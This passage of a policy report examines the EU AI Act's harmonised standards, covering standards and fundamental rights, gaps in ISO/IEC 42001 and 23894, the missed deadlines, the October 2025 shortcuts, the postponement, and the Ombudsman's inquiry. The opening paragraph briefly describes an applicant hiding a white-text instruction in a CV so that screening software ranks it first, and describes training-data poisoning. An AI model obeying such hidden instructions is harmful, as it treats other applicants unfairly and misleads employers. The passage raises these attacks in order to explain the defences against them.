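The cybersecurity standard supports Article 15(5), which covers attacks on the AI itself as well as on the computers that run it. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the software to rank their CV first. Someone might also tamper with the training data, which is known as poisoning. An ordinary check of passwords and servers could miss both attacks. The company could use a threat assessment and the results of simulated attacks as evidence that it had looked for such weaknesses.

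### Can standards deal with fundamental rights?

If the software shortlists fewer women for the same vacancy, this may be unlawful discrimination, depending partly on whether the employer can justify the criteria behind the gap. Critics object that technical committees should not settle such questions. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) insists that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights.

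*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) criticised the proposed Act and the draft standardisation request for not explaining how standards and fundamental rights relate. It still argued for including rights in the standards, because some of the main risks of AI are risks to rights. For example, a standard that ignored discrimination would cover hiring software badly.

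The risk management draft partly addresses the objection by requiring a procedure and leaving the final judgment to the law. An engineer can measure a gap between groups without having to decide whether it is justified, which a court can do. The presumption of conformity also applies only to the AI Act, so a company that followed every standard could still lose a case under Irish equality law.

However, the draft lets the provider decide how much risk to accept before the product goes on sale, and the provider profits from selling it. Requiring providers to consult applicants or their representatives would be a stronger safeguard than the recommendation in the quality management draft. ANEC, an outside group that represents consumers, did at least contribute to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

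### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 were not enough

Besides ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 already covered AI-related risk. ELOT's *ΕΛΟΤ EN ISO/IEC 23894* describes it as guidance that helps organisations make risk management part of their AI activities.

ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. For the Dublin company, losing its largest customer would be a risk in this sense. The company could also make fair treatment of applicants an objective, but it would not have to. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and the people harmed are mostly outside the company. JTC 21's risk management draft therefore excludes risks faced by organisations.

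ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar gap. Naderi and colleagues found that it has no equivalent to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard has controls for managing data, but an organisation can choose which controls to apply.

The standard's project editor came from NSAI's committee, and the Irish edition, I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, is still useful to the company. Naderi and colleagues rate the standard's overlap with EN 18286 as high on leadership, planning, staff, documents and reviews, so the company could reuse much of its work in those areas. A certificate may also reassure customers in countries where the AI Act does not apply. It shows that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but it does not show that the company's ranking software treats applicants lawfully.

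The main argument for reusing international standards is cost. A Dublin company that also sells in London and New York would prefer one set of procedures, and a small firm may struggle to maintain two. The argument for separate European standards is that a provider should not gain a legal advantage by following a document that omits part of the law. On quality management and risk, the argument for separate standards seems stronger, because the international standards start from the organisation's aims.

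A compromise is to reuse what fits and write only what is missing. The proposal for the risk management standard, published by BSI, was to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and fill the gaps. The resulting 71-page draft takes many of its definitions from product safety, so the gaps were evidently large. Reuse has worked better for logging, where the European draft refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for some requirements and adds others needed to meet the Act.

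## Why the standards came late, and the dispute over speeding them up

The Commission originally set a deadline of April 2025 for the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and then missed the extended deadline of August 2025. EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to gain legal effect, more than 17 months after the original deadline.

### The missed deadlines

| Date | Event | Months from the original deadline |
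|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request | 23 before |
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes the final AI Act | 9½ before |
| End of April 2025 | Original deadline | 0 |
| 31 August 2025 | Extended deadline | 4 after |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry on EN 18286 opens | 6 after |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 | 13 after |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC announces its publication | 15 after |
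| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it | 17½ after |
| End of December 2026 | Target that CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025 for the key standards | 20 after |

In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. Two months later, the Commission still chose August 2025 as the new deadline, though it must have known that CEN and CENELEC would miss it.

They will almost certainly miss their own target too. The European Parliament's research service found on 21 October 2026 that all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development. Most are not known to have reached public enquiry.

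### Why drafting took so long

The timetable explains part of the delay. The European Commission based its first request on the proposed Act, and almost 14 of the 23 months allowed had passed before the final text appeared. The public enquiry and formal vote together take at least 20 weeks, which left about five months to align the drafts with the final law and deal with comments. JTC 21 also started slowly. It did not propose the quality management standard until spring 2024, almost a year after the request.

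The committee's size is another common explanation for the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who works on standards and chairs the AIQI Consortium, calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the standards community has seen, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. About 200 people registered for its November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to ETUC.

But more people did not necessarily mean more drafting. According to the JTC 21 secretariat's slides, published by the Council of the EU, many of the experts who joined were new to writing standards. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A committee can have hundreds of members and still have too few who can draft a testable requirement. Most of them have other jobs, and as volunteers they can't be ordered to meet a deadline. In December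 2025, more than seven months after the original deadline, ETUC was still asking in its newsletter for contributions to the dataset standard.

CEN-CENELEC and Smith also point to the need for consensus. The clearest example is the risk management standard, whose committee draft drew more than 1,300 comments. The working group then had to review over 400 "reconsideration requests", apparently from people who disagreed with how it had handled earlier comments. Still, CEN and CENELEC have always worked by consensus, so the Commission could have allowed for this when it set the deadlines.

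The lack of usable international standards explains the delay less well. Smith argues that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art, which is plausible for bias or attacks on AI models. But the Commission rejected the international standard on AI management systems, and the European text written in its place was finished first. Reusing international standards can also cause delay. The European logging draft relies partly on ISO/IEC 24970, which was at enquiry until February 2026.

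The European Commission also sent drafts back. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Later that year it asked for improvements to the cybersecurity draft, and the drafters began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise".

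These reviews added time, but a finished standard that the Commission refused to cite would have been much less useful to companies. The Commission told the Copenhagen plenary that it would now assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This should reveal problems earlier, though it may also have delayed some enquiries in 2026.

Late standards are common in EU product law. Smith mentions medical devices, radio equipment and a cement standard whose revision has taken more than ten years. For the AI Act, the best-supported causes of delay are the short timetable and the shortage of experienced drafters. Nobody has published figures on how many months of delay each one caused.

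### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on two shortcuts. One of them was to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments".

Second, a draft that won a positive enquiry vote could go straight to publication without a formal vote. The ordinary rules already allow this if JTC 21 makes no technical changes after the enquiry. The plan for handling comments from the enquiry was unusual. CEN-CENELEC explained that if the formal vote was skipped, JTC 21 would address them in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The published standard might therefore contain mistakes that commenters had already pointed out.

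On 23 October, the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports their argument that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. They knew the drafts better than almost anyone, but they were also objecting to losing control of their own projects.

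CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the step was "exceptional" and meant to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their fuller statement, they added that the group would only help consolidate the drafts and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone.

This answers only part of the objection. Working groups, which normally write the text, could only comment on it here. An open enquiry is also a weaker safeguard if the comments cannot change the first edition.

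Critics also thought the Commission had influenced the decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* describes the boards as acting under pressure from the Commission, and reports calls to pause the work until its relationship with SC 42's international standards was clear. The Commission has confirmed that it urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delay. It did not mention asking for these particular shortcuts, but its officials supported them in Copenhagen.

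The measures do not seem to have brought the work back on schedule. The plans below come from ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, published two months after the boards' decision.

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | At enquiry in some countries from May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Logging went to enquiry on 28 May; no confirmed enquiry for the other two |
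| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry on 11 February 2026 | No confirmed enquiry |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | No confirmed enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | Comments resolved by the end of January 2026 | No confirmed enquiry |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | No confirmed enquiry |

The shortcuts probably saved little time, if any. The logging draft reached enquiry four months behind a plan made after the shortcuts, although the drafts might have been even later without the small group.

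### Did EN 18286 skip the formal vote?

EN 18286 probably did go through a formal vote. iTeh's catalogue shows one closing on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC announced that the standard was approved in June. It did not say how, but the dates fit. An eight-week vote ending on 11 June would have opened in mid-April, giving JTC 21 12 weeks to deal with comments after the enquiry closed on 22 January. JTC 21 did revise the text, since the final version has different subclause numbers from the enquiry draft.

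Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, which is probably when a later formal step took place. EN 18286 was about to enter enquiry when the boards met, so it is unlikely to have been one of the six most delayed drafts.

### What NSAI loses without a formal vote

Under the ordinary procedure, a national body sees how JTC 21 has handled its comments before it casts its final vote. Suppose NSAI supports most of the logging draft but objects to how long providers must keep logs about job applicants. It can submit a comment during the enquiry, read the revised text, and vote no if the problem remains.

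Without the formal vote, NSAI has to decide at the enquiry. It can vote yes and wait for the next version to have its comments dealt with, or vote no to a standard it mostly supports. Germany faces the same choice, but a German no vote is far more likely to block a standard. Ireland relies mainly on its comments, so it loses more when those comments are deferred.

Irish experts would therefore need to get their changes in earlier, through the working groups. That is harder for the six delayed drafts, because the small group does the final drafting. It is not known whether the group includes anyone from Ireland. NSAI is not known to have taken a public position on the October measures. It may have welcomed them, since Irish companies also gain from having standards sooner.

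### How the delay changed the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, with no standard ready, the Commission proposed making the rules' start date depend on the availability of standards and other support. Even without standards, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems by 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems by 2 August 2028.

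The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, drops the link to standards and fixes those two dates as the starting dates. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament, about nine weeks before the original date for Annex III.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
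| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The late standards were one reason for the postponement. Another was that some member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

The main arguments for postponement are about cost and certainty. Smith argues that without standards, companies must find other ways to demonstrate compliance, which is more complex and expensive. Manufacturers had already faced such costs under the radio equipment rules. Until the EU cited standards for some of the rules' cybersecurity requirements in 2025, nearly all the manufacturers affected had to plan for an outside assessment instead of doing their own.

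One argument against postponement is that the duties come from the Act, and a company can meet them without a standard. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet in April 2025 that the standards "are not mandatory" and that the Commission might offer temporary guidance (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). Postponement also delays protection for the people the Act is meant to protect. If a biased ranking tool rejects someone in spring 2027, that person can still use equality law, but the AI Act will not yet have required the provider to test the tool for bias.

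The Commission's original proposal would also have given companies helping to write the standards a reason to work slowly. The rules would have applied sooner if the standards were ready early, so these companies could have delayed their own obligations until the proposal's latest dates. The fixed dates remove that incentive, unless companies expect lawmakers to postpone the rules again.

The argument for more time seems stronger for Annex I than for Annex III, because some manufacturers of regulated products may lose the right to assess their own products if standards are missing, while most Annex III providers can do their own assessments either way. Annex III still got the longer postponement, mainly because its original date was so close. Ireland's position on this in the Council is unclear.

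Even the new dates may be too early for some standards. EN 18286 took just under 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the Annex III rules apply. Skipping the formal vote and the revision before it could save up to 20 weeks, which would move the cut-off to early May 2027. The shortcut that the project leaders opposed may become more tempting as the date approaches.

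### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, three months before the October measures. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. In particular, it asked for experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents to be published, and for consultants to disclose their clients. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

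Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that this seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law, in which the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must subject such work to "detailed monitoring".

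The Commission answered on 12 February 2026. It accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. It will assess the finished standards with its own experts rather than outside consultants.

The European Commission conceded less on transparency. It argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it could not publish experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The online platform that JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert, so it would not show that an Irish expert had moved from a university to a technology company.

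The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is only weak evidence against the complaint, because a headcount does not show who writes the text, and an "independent" may be a consultant with undisclosed clients, which was one of the complainant's concerns. The Commission's better example is Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group for small firms, which leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

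Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

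The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also made suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow, and encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. She announced this request on 27 November.

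Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should take charge of politically contested digital standards itself, through common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Irish government would then speak for Ireland on those rules in place of NSAI. Publishing members' affiliations would be a much smaller change, and NSAI could probably do it for its own mirror committee if the members agreed.
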